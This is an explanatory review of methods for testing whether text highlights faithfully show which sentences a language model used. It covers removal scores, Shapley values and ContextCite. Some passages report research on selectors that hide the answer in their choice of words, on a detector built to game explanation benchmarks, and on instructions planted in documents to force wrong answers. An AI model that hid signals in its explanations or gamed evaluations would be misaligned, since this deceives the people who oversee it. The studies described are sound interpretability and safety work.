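People chose the marked words in all these datasets. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out that researchers treat human evidence as the gold standard for machine highlights, even though highlights that resemble it may not score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

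### Scores for a ranking of sentences

Many methods give every sentence a number instead of simply marking some of them. To test such a ranking, one can remove the top-ranked part of the text at several sizes and average the results. With $H_k$ as the part removed at the $k$-th of $K$ sizes, the average is, in simplified form:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, p(A \mid C) - p(A \mid C \setminus H_k) \,\big]$$

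DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens and removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The average result across these percentages is usually called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and one can calculate it for sufficiency in the same way.

Averaging the loss over successive removals helps with redundant sentences. If a method ranks S3 first and S4 second, the loss is 0.02 after one removal and 0.85 after two, for an average of 0.44. But this works only if the method ranks the two sentences next to each other. If it ranks S5 (the market is held on Saturdays) second instead, S4 is still in the text after two removals, and the loss stays small.

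Long answers need a different scale. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.005. If removing a sentence cuts that in half, comprehensiveness is less than 0.003, although the sentence clearly mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore compare logarithms. For a response $R$ to a query $Q$, their top-$k$ log-probability drop is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus H_k, Q)$$

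where $H_k$ now contains the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. Halving the probability gives a drop of 0.69 whether the answer started at 0.9 or at 0.005. In the Harwick example, the drop is 0.02 when $k = 1$ and 2.89 when $k = 2$.

This measure looks only at the top of the ranking. Their second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the numbers together. It starts with a set of random removals. For each removal $v_i$, one records the actual probability of the original answer, $f(v_i)$, and a prediction, $\hat{f}(v_i)$, which is the sum of the scores of the sentences that remain. The result is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

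$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat{f}(v_1), \dots, \hat{f}(v_m)\}\big)$$

Suppose a method gives S3 a score of 2, S4 a score of 1 and the other sentences 0. It predicts 3 for the full text, 2 without S4, 1 without S3 and 0 without either. The actual probabilities are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.05. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. If the method had scored S4 above S3, the correlation would be 0.8.

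The predictions fall in equal steps, while the actual probabilities barely change and then drop sharply. Rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, so a method can score perfectly here without representing that S3 and S4 can substitute for each other.

### Shortened texts are unfamiliar texts

The best-known objection to all these tests is that deletion creates out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the model's training data. If the answer changes, it may be because the evidence is missing or because the remaining text is unusual.

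Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be in image recognition. Replacing a random 90% of each test image's pixels with a neutral colour reduced their model's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still contained most of the information, but the first model had been unable to use it.

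The remove-and-retrain test deletes the parts that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. In a trial on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, the features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until the informative features began to be removed.

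Retraining has a serious drawback for explaining a particular answer, because it tests a different model from the one that gave the answer. The new model may also learn to use evidence that the old one ignored, so the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% doesn't measure only how strange the altered inputs are. Redundancy remains a problem too, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a fact is gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and look for sudden drops as more is removed. The method also takes a lot of computation, since they built 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that the procedure has a persistent bias towards blurry image explanations, a problem with no obvious counterpart in text.

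Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject Hooker and colleagues' framing of the objection. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clearly the change to its input. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to that change. Suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words, and one tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in that training. The model hasn't learned what to do with the placeholder alone, so its output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Part of the word's importance score therefore comes from those accidents, although people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned.

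Hase and colleagues train models on each original example and on a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but made the models much more stable when tokens were missing. It also lowered the comprehensiveness scores of LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a surrogate model to the results, by between 7 and 16 points (out of 100) on each of the five datasets in their main comparison. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores had been easier to get when the shortened inputs were unfamiliar to the model. But training on fragments may also have made the models rely on more of the text, in which case some of the drop reflects a real change in how they worked.

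An easier option is to remove text in a way that disrupts the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs to ordinary models. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or set the model's attention to them to zero. On one dataset of film reviews, deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. However, Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deletion and masking, so the choice may matter little for some purposes.

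All of these experiments removed pixels or tokens from the inputs of fairly small models. The objection is probably weaker for sentences, because the Harwick text is still a normal paragraph without S3, and chatbots are trained on contexts of many lengths. It still partly applies, since deleting a sentence can leave a later "it" or "the second inspection" with nothing to refer to.

### Comparisons between models

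Researchers can also go wrong when they use these scores to decide which of two models has the more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues built two simple models that add up four inputs with fixed weights, so the true importance of each input is known. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing inputs from most to least important gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are exactly right, and the second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

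Redundancy further lowers the highest average that any ranking can reach. That maximum was 0.60 when either of two inputs was enough, as with S3 and S4, and 0.925 when the model needed both.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and text:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

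In tests on short restaurant and business reviews, the typical upper limit on the score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which model was rated more faithful, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. Someone who only wants the best method for one model can therefore usually skip rescaling.

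Finding the limits takes many runs of the model. An exact search tries every order of removal, and there are more than 3.6 million orders for ten sentences. An approximate search that keeps the five most promising orders at each step would need about 2,000 runs for twenty sentences. Rescaling also doesn't fix the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the limits come from the same shortened texts.

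### High scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can raise both scores without changing the answers or the highlights. They placed a detector in front of an ordinary classifier to identify whether an input is a complete text, a highlight alone, or a text with its highlight removed. Complete texts go to the classifier as usual. The system reports full confidence in the predicted label when it receives a highlight alone, and zero confidence when the highlight has been removed.

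On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of highlights based on the model's attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the quality of the predictions did not change. Even the score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME reached with the unaltered classifier. The new scores correctly describe how the altered system treats fragments, but they do not show how it treats a complete review, which is what a reader wants to know.

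Developers would have to build such a detector deliberately, so this is not a reason to distrust every published score. The risk is greater when they train a model to do well on the tests, since training could produce a similar trick unintentionally. The trick works only when the fragments are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues' highlights were the top 10% of tokens, and the fragments looked nothing like a review. A context missing one or two whole sentences would be harder to spot.

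A removal score also favours methods that work by removal. In DeYoung and colleagues' results on FEVER, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for a method based on gradients (how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in each token's internal representation), 0.04 for attention and 0.03 for random choice. LIME chooses words by deleting some and measuring how the output changes, which is very close to what the test does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in the top-$k$ test with $k = 1$, no method can beat deleting each sentence in turn, because that method carries out the test in advance.

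Hase and colleagues searched for the highlights with the best scores. Their simplest method tries random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. When both methods had the same limit on model runs, typically 1,000, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

Deletion tests favor highlighting methods that themselves work by deleting sentences. That is fair if a highlight is only meant to show that the answer would change without those sentences. It becomes a problem when researchers use the same scores to conclude that attention or gradients are unfaithful. Edin and colleagues note that, according to critics, such a test may only measure how closely one explanation method resembles another. Settling that requires cases where the true cause is known in some other way.

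### Planting the cause

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such cases by teaching models an invented rule. They added made-up tokens to some of the texts in collections of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token means the label is 0 and another means it is 1, whatever the text expresses. In a second version, the token counts only if another special token is also present. In a third, two tokens appear and their order determines the label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger, so the models still had to learn the ordinary task.

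Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted rule. On new texts that all contained the rule, the trained models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models that had never seen the rule scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones, and a faithful method should rank them first.

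The table shows the share of planted tokens that three methods ranked at the top for short film reviews. "Gradient" is the overall size of the gradient for each token, and "gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the token's internal representation. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order.

| Method | Model | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
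| Gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No method was best for both models. For BERT, the plain gradient beat LIME, whereas DeYoung and colleagues found the opposite using removal scores. This fits the suspicion that the removal scores were biased but can't prove it, because the two studies used different models and forms of the gradient. Small technical choices also mattered. Averaging the parts of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring their overall size, cut its result from 0.99 to about 0.4.

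Planted rules are a crude test, because a made-up token that always decides the label is a much clearer cause than anything in an ordinary document. A method that finds the token may still miss subtler influences. Bastings and colleagues found some evidence of this, since several methods that were almost perfect with one token did much worse with two.

The same approach can work with sentences. One could change the date in S3 to an invented one, delete S4, and ask the question again. If the model answers with the invented date, it can't have got it from training or elsewhere in the text, so S3 must be the cause. Planting a single sentence is the easy case. To test whether a method could explain an answer like "March 2022", one would have to plant two facts in separate sentences and ask a question that needs both. Sun and colleagues in Copenhagen have developed a framework for evaluating highlights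 of how models use their context.

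## Are highlights faithful when the model may read only the selected sentences?

Planting a sentence reveals the cause of an answer only in texts a researcher has altered. Another approach is to build the system so that the source of every answer is known in advance. In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks sentences or words from the text, and a predictor answers from that selection alone. If the predictor received only S3 of the Harwick text, it can't have taken "June 2023" from S4.

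Most research on this design dates from 2016 to 2021 and used small models trained to classify texts, so its numbers are out of date. But the design's main weakness doesn't depend on model size, and newer systems that choose sentences before writing share part of it.

### Training a selector without marked evidence

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two parts together on beer reviews. The training data contained the reviewers' ratings for look, smell and so on, but no marked evidence. For each text $x$ with correct rating $y$, the selector outputs a list $z$ with a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. Training looks for the selector (gen) and predictor (enc) with the lowest average cost:

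$$\min_{\text{gen},\,\text{enc}} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{gen}(x)} \Big[ \|\text{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| \Big]$$

The first term is the prediction error when the predictor receives only the kept words. The second counts the kept words, which penalises long selections. The third counts switches between keeping and dropping. The selections (0,0,1,1,0) and (0,1,0,1,0) both keep two words, but the first has two switches and the second has four, so the third term favours unbroken phrases. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much brevity and continuity matter compared with accuracy.

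A selector that makes yes-or-no choices is hard to train. Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, guided by how each adjustment changes the error. If the selector either keeps S3 or drops it, most small adjustments change nothing, and a few abruptly flip the choice. Lei and colleagues instead have the selector output probabilities and train it to minimise the expected loss, which changes smoothly. Computing that expectation exactly would require evaluating every possible selection, and there are 32 for five sentences and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. They therefore sample a few selections and make those with low loss more likely.

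Sampling gives a noisy signal. If the selector happens to keep S3 and S5 and the predictor gets the answer right, both sentences receive credit, whether or not both helped. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained this type of model on single sentences from film reviews five times, each from a different random starting point, and its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also found that the model tended to select either the whole text or nothing.

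When training succeeded, the selections were on topic. For ratings of a beer's look, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about its look, compared with 81% for a method based on attention. Knowing that the selected words are on topic does little to explain why the predicted rating was high or low.

### Scoring each sentence alone

The model that Glockner and colleagues trained to answer from each sentence separately needs no sampling. It scores every label for each sentence, read together with the claim or question, and once more for the claim or question alone. The highest label score for candidate $i$ is its confidence $c_i$, and $l_i$ is its prediction error. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

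$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

The weights always add up to 1, so the model can't reduce the total by having low confidence in every sentence. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the most confident candidate. Suppose the claim is "The Harwick bridge reopened in 2023", and the error is 0.1 with S3 and 0.7 with S5. Equal weights give a total of 0.40, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.16. The model therefore learns to assign high confidence to sentences that let it solve the task, without labels identifying those sentences.

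The table compares its accuracy with that of BERT reading the whole text, and with a pipeline whose selector learned from human evidence.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole text | 90.2% | 67.7% | 90.1% |
| Single sentence, trained on labels | 90.1% | 66.8% | 60.6% |
| Single sentence, trained on labels and human evidence | 90.7% | 69.1% | 85.8% |
| Pipeline with selector trained on human evidence | 87.8% | 65.0% | 86.0% |

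Restricting the model to one sentence barely reduced its performance on FEVER, where one sentence is usually enough to settle the claim. The restriction failed on film reviews because a negative review often praises the actors before condemning the film, and no single sentence shows which remark the reviewer considered decisive. Training on evidence marked by humans largely solved this problem by teaching the model which sentences express the overall verdict.

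On MultiRC, where no single sentence should be enough to answer a question, Glockner and colleagues found that the model tended to choose sentences that shared words with the question and answer. A version that could choose pairs of sentences rarely did so without human-annotated evidence.

The model may also base its verdict on the claim itself, which it reads alongside every sentence. The label-trained model had an F1 score of about 90 on ordinary FEVER, but only 65 on 717 examples that other researchers had constructed so that the claim's wording gives no clue to the verdict. A highlighted sentence may therefore be the only part of the document that the model used and still have contributed little to the verdict.

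### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training with a method called FRESH, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts and use its attention or gradients to score each word's importance.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept text.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one gives the answer. The best version reached an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of each film review, compared with 0.95 with the whole text. It reached 0.67 with 20% of each MultiRC passage, compared with 0.68 with the whole passage. F1 fell more for single sentences from film reviews, from 0.90 to 0.81.

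The classifier could apparently do about as well with FRESH's unbroken passages from MultiRC as with the whole text, but the passages often lacked what a person needs to judge an answer. People judged 69% of the answers correctly with these passages, compared with 65% with random passages of the same length and 87% with human-marked evidence.

A selector trained on human evidence, as in the pipeline above, learns to imitate annotators and gets no feedback from the predictor. The two parts therefore have little opportunity to develop shared conventions that people can't interpret. But people must first mark the evidence in thousands of texts. Jain and colleagues also found that adding such evidence to FRESH improved accuracy slightly on one dataset and not at all on another.

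### An answer hidden in the choice

Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction", and the same argument applies to any select-then-predict model. The predictor receives only the selected text, so nothing else in the document can affect its output directly, however complicated the predictor is. A highlight added to an ordinary model's answer doesn't have this guarantee.

The selector has usually read the whole text, even when the model that answers reads only the selected sentences. Deleting an unselected sentence before the selection may therefore change which sentences are selected, and so change the answer, even though deleting it afterwards can't. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why the selector chose a particular passage.

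In the worst case, the selector works out the answer and uses its choice as a signal. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates this with a selector that passes on the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The same trick works with the Harwick sentences:

| Claim | Selector's own verdict | Sentence passed on | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened in 2023. | Supported | S1 (closed in March 2021) | Supported |
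| The bridge reopened in 2022. | Refuted | S5 (market on Saturdays) | Refuted |

The predictor has learned to answer "supported" when it receives the first sentence and "refuted" when it receives the last. It is always right and uses only the highlighted sentence, but neither sentence shows whether the claim is true. The selector found the answer in S3 or S4, which are never highlighted.

These highlights would at least look odd, but a selector could signal its verdict less obviously by passing on S3 for "supported" and S4 for "refuted". Both sentences give the date as June 2023, so both are good evidence for either verdict, but the choice between them could still reveal the answer. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with film reviews. An ordinary classifier decides whether the review is positive, and the selector then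 picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. The highlight would look sensible to people, but it wouldn't explain how the classifier reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure that needs no code. In their invented review, the reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on "disappointed", which will lead the predictor to a negative verdict. The predictor does respond to the meaning of "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the outcome, and the highlight doesn't show this.

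### Evidence from trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real selections carry such signals. They gave a new classifier only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words, and had it predict the original model's decision. For models of the type Lei and colleagues built, it was correct 69% of the time on long film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41% on news topics (chance is 25%). For FRESH, the figures were 54% and 35%, so separate training seems to reduce the signal without removing it.

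These results show that the information was available, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used it. The pattern also reflects a text's length and the position of its strongest words, which could differ between labels even if the selector isn't using the pattern to signal the label.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports more informative results, from experiments that include a selector that explicitly predicts the label before choosing words and a separate classifier that reads only the words left over. The table shows the results on short beer reviews, with about eight words selected from each.

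| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Trained jointly with the predictor | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with a penalty for informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

An ordinary classifier scores 87.1% when it reads the whole review. The selector that predicted the label first came close to that score with eight words, yet it left out even more useful text than random selection did. Its selections probably worked as a code for the label.

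The strongest evidence comes from a Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), which used BERT-sized models on FEVER and let the selector choose words from both the claim and the document. A predictor that hasn't seen the claim shouldn't be able to tell whether the document supports it, and a model trained on the documents alone was right only 56% of the time. Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing any part of the claim. The selected text no longer included any of the claim, but the predictor was still right about 80% of the time. The selector's choice of words from the document must have conveyed the missing information.

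One of these highlights consisted almost entirely of the repeated words "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", and the predictor correctly labelled the claim as supported. Holvoet couldn't find the rule behind such selections. The selector may have picked words in the document that also appeared in the claim, which would give the predictor information about the claim without showing it the claim.

The penalty forced the models into this behaviour, but some models learned it without a penalty. Normally trained models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point, and some of those that selected 2% to 4% still reached 75% to 77% accuracy.

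To measure the problem, Holvoet gives the same selections to an outside predictor that was trained separately on whole texts. With $\psi$ as the selector, $\phi$ as its own predictor and $\phi^*$ as the outside one, the degree of unfaithfulness is the difference in their accuracy:

$$u(\phi, \psi) = \text{acc}\big(\phi(x \cdot \psi(x))\big) - \text{acc}\big(\phi^*(x \cdot \psi(x))\big)$$

In the Harwick example with S1 and S5, the selector's own predictor is always right and an outside one can only guess, so $u$ is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Holvoet's best models had a $u$ of 0.33 when they couldn't select the claim, and 0.03 to 0.07 when they could. Some of the gap may arise because the outside predictor has never seen such fragments. The measure misses the better-disguised code, because if the selector selects S3 or S4, an outside predictor can answer from the sentence's content, and $u$ is 0 even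 if the selector's own predictor relies on the code. One could test for that code by giving the selector's own predictor S4 with a true claim and checking whether its answer changes to "refuted".

### Attempts to prevent it

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third model that tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and rewards the selector when that model fails. This lowered the accuracy from leftover words to 73.6% (last row of the table above), which is still above the roughly 50% expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues object that a selector can make the third model fail and still use its code to signal the label. In the Harwick case, it could select both S3 and S4, then add S1 for "supported" or S5 for "refuted". The extra evidence would make the highlight look better and the code harder to notice.

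Holvoet instead penalises the selector when its own predictor and an outside predictor give different outputs for the same selection. The average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when the models selected 10% of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when they selected 20%, with similar accuracy. Part of this improvement is expected, because the training penalty and the score both depend on agreement with an outside predictor. But the models also selected more of the claim, at least 60% in every run, which suggests that the selections themselves improved.

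Jacovi and Goldberg propose selecting the evidence after the prediction instead of before it. The predictor answers from the whole text, the selector then looks for a passage, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the passage alone. Because the selector works after the decision, it can't influence the answer or reduce accuracy. But the highlight then shows only that the passage is sufficient for the answer, and the model may have relied on something else. Zheng and colleagues prefer evidence chosen before the prediction, and argue that people must also be able to understand how the selector chooses it. They replaced single words with synonyms and found that, when the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who tried to match selections to sentences did about as well as chance.

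The single-sentence model of Glockner and colleagues largely avoids the hidden code because no part of it reads the whole document. Its confidence in S1 depends only on S1 and the claim, so it can't find the answer in S3 and signal it by choosing S1. However, it also can't combine facts from two sentences, so it couldn't work out how long the Harwick bridge was shut.

### Choosing the sentences before writing

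Large language models can follow the same approach without special training. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), Google's Gemini model first copies relevant passages, often shorter than a sentence, from the source documents. It then groups them into a plan with one group per output sentence, and writes the answer from the plan. Each group becomes the highlight for its sentence.

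Human annotators compared the results with those of a prompt that had Gemini answer and cite whole documents at the same time. For long answers to questions, the highlights fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for the document citations, and checking took 35 seconds instead of 59. For summaries, checking took 22 seconds instead of 47, but the highlights fully supported 79.9% of sentences, compared with 89.3% for the document citations.

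In *LAQuer*, the model can read text outside the highlights as it writes, because it receives the documents with the chosen passages marked, although the paper describes the generation as "constrained to these selected spans". Annotators judged 109 generated sentences unsupported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the details missing from the highlights were often in the same sentence as the highlight or the next one, where the model had apparently picked them up. These highlights therefore lack the one guarantee the older models provided, that the model read only the selected text.

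*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a strict separation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads all the documents and writes a short computer program for each sentence of the answer. The program specifies which source sentences to use and what to do with them, such as paraphrase one or merge two. Separate calls to the model carry out these steps on the chosen sentences, and the system cites every input sentence. The table compares this with asking GPT-4o to answer and cite sentences in one go. An automatic judge scored whether the cited sentences supported the answer.

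| Task | Support score (F1), one go | Support score (F1), program | Answer quality, one go | Answer quality, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 54.2 | 79.4 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| Long-form questions | 54.0 | 82.8 | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Summaries of several documents | 55.2 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 19.3 |

Answer quality here is measured by how closely answers match reference answers, and Wan and colleagues report that human judges saw a smaller drop in quality. Some of the gain in support comes from the system citing something for every sentence, whereas GPT-4o on its own left 16% to 36% of sentences uncited.

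A secret code is much less likely here than in the older models, because the planning and writing steps were not trained together in a way that would reward one. The planner can still determine the answer. If it took the repair plan in S2 as fact and passed on only S1 and S2, the writer would produce "March 2022". The highlights would correctly show where that date came from, but not that the planner had read S3 and left it out. The planner also writes instructions, such as which points to emphasise when merging two sentences, and could state the answer there. Readers can inspect those instructions, unlike a code hidden in the choice of words. The writing model may also add facts from its parametric memory, and a support score would catch only those that the cited sentences don't contain.

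Wan and colleagues also use the method on finished answers, giving GPT-4o an existing answer and having it write a program that could have produced it. On long-form questions, the cited sentences matched human annotations better than those from a plain request for citations, with an F1 of 47.4 compared with 7.8. Wan and colleagues call this a form of contributive attribution, but that is hard to defend because the answer already existed when GPT-4o wrote the program. The cited sentences show how someone could have written the answer from the sources, and they would be the same even if the original writer had never seen those sources.

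## How does removing sentences show which ones mattered?

An ordinary chatbot reads the whole text before it answers, so finding out which sentences it used takes an experiment. The simplest one is leave-one-out. One deletes a single sentence, runs the model again, records how far the probability of the original answer falls, then restores the sentence and deletes the next. For a response $R$ to a query $Q$ with context $C$, the score of sentence $s_i$ is

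$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

In these runs, the model computes how probable its original answer would have been, without generating new text. A context of $n$ sentences takes $n + 1$ runs, including one with the full text.

Leave-one-out fails on the Harwick text because S3 and S4 can replace each other. Deleting either one lowers the probability of "June 2023" by at most 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.85. A system that highlights high-scoring sentences would highlight neither of them.

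Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured how badly leave-one-out can fail when evidence is repeated. They planted the same instruction, to give a particular wrong answer, at five random places in long documents. They then cut the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the output of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Only 17% to 21% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained any planted text, because when one copy of the instruction was removed, the other four still led the model to the same answer.

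The reverse method is to give the model one passage at a time and see whether it produces the same answer. In the same experiment, 94% to 98% of the passages this method identified contained planted text. But it works poorly when an answer needs two passages. In another trial, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues planted one sentence stating Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages one at a time found only 14% of the planted passages. It would fail in the same way on the wrong Harwick answer, "March 2022", which combines a date from S1 with a duration from S2.

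### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines these two tests with everything in between. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty context one by one, in random order. A sentence's Shapley value is the average rise in the answer's probability at the moment that sentence goes in, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

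$N$ is the set of all $n$ sentences, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the original answer when the model is given only the sentences in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the $n$ sentences in which exactly the sentences in $S$ come before sentence $i$.

Suppose that S1, S2 and S5 don't affect the probability of "June 2023", so only the order of S3 and S4 matters. With neither sentence, the probability is 0.05. Adding S3 before S4 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.89, a gain of 0.84. Adding S3 after S4 raises it from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The average gain for S3 is 0.43. The gains for S4 are 0.83 and 0.01, which average 0.42. Both sentences now get a high score, and the two scores add up to their joint effect of 0.85.

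The problem is cost. An exact calculation needs the answer's probability for every subset of sentences, which means 32 runs for five sentences and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98. In practice people sample some random orders and average over those, at $n$ runs per order. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a bound on the sampling error. If $v$ always lies between 0 and $B$, then with $M$ sampled orders and probability at least $1 - \delta$, every estimate is within

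$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the true Shapley value. To get all 98 scores within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 1,650 orders, or some 160,000 runs of the model. That is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer orders can be enough, but even 20 orders would take almost 2,000 runs.

Chen and colleagues avoid the heavy computation by training a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question, then computing Shapley values from those estimates. Because the network learned from evidence that people had marked, its scores measure how useful sentences are as evidence in general and can't show which ones a particular language model used.

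### ContextCite and the linear surrogate

The method that most later work builds on or compares itself with is ContextCite, from 2024. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also remove many sentences at once, but they fit a simple formula to the results instead of averaging over orders. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences to keep, with each sentence having an even chance of staying in. Write the choice as a list $v$ with a 1 for every kept sentence and a 0 for every deleted one.
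2. Run the model on the shortened context and compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original statement. For one statement in a longer answer, this leaves the earlier part of the answer as it was.
3. Repeat for $m$ random subsets.
4. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the result of a removal by adding up one weight for each sentence still present. The weights are the scores.

A sum of weights can take any value, but a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1. ContextCite therefore predicts the logit of the probability, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no limits. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.90 has a logit of 2.2, and 0.05 has a logit of −2.9. The weights $w$ and a constant $b$ then come from a form of regression called LASSO:

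$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\operatorname{logit} f(v_j) - b - \sum_{i} w_i v_{j,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second part is a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, so a sentence gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

In the Harwick example, about a quarter of the random subsets would lack both S3 and S4, and these are the runs in which the probability collapses. If all four combinations of the two sentences turn up equally often, and one ignores the penalty, S3 gets a weight of 2.62 and S4 gets 2.52. So ContextCite would highlight both. (Fitted to raw probabilities instead of logits, the same regression would give 0.43 and 0.42, exactly the Shapley values. The two methods agree when there are only two sentences to share the credit, but not in general.)

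The surrogate describes the relationship between the two sentences less accurately. Converted back to probabilities, its predictions are 0.97 with both sentences (the true value is 0.90), 0.71 with S3 alone (0.89), 0.69 with S4 alone (0.88) and 0.15 with neither (0.05). Someone who took the weights literally would expect removing either sentence to lower the answer's probability sharply, but it falls by at most 0.02.

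### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needs only 32 runs to explain the answer. Ordinary regression couldn't do this, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit the 32 results perfectly.

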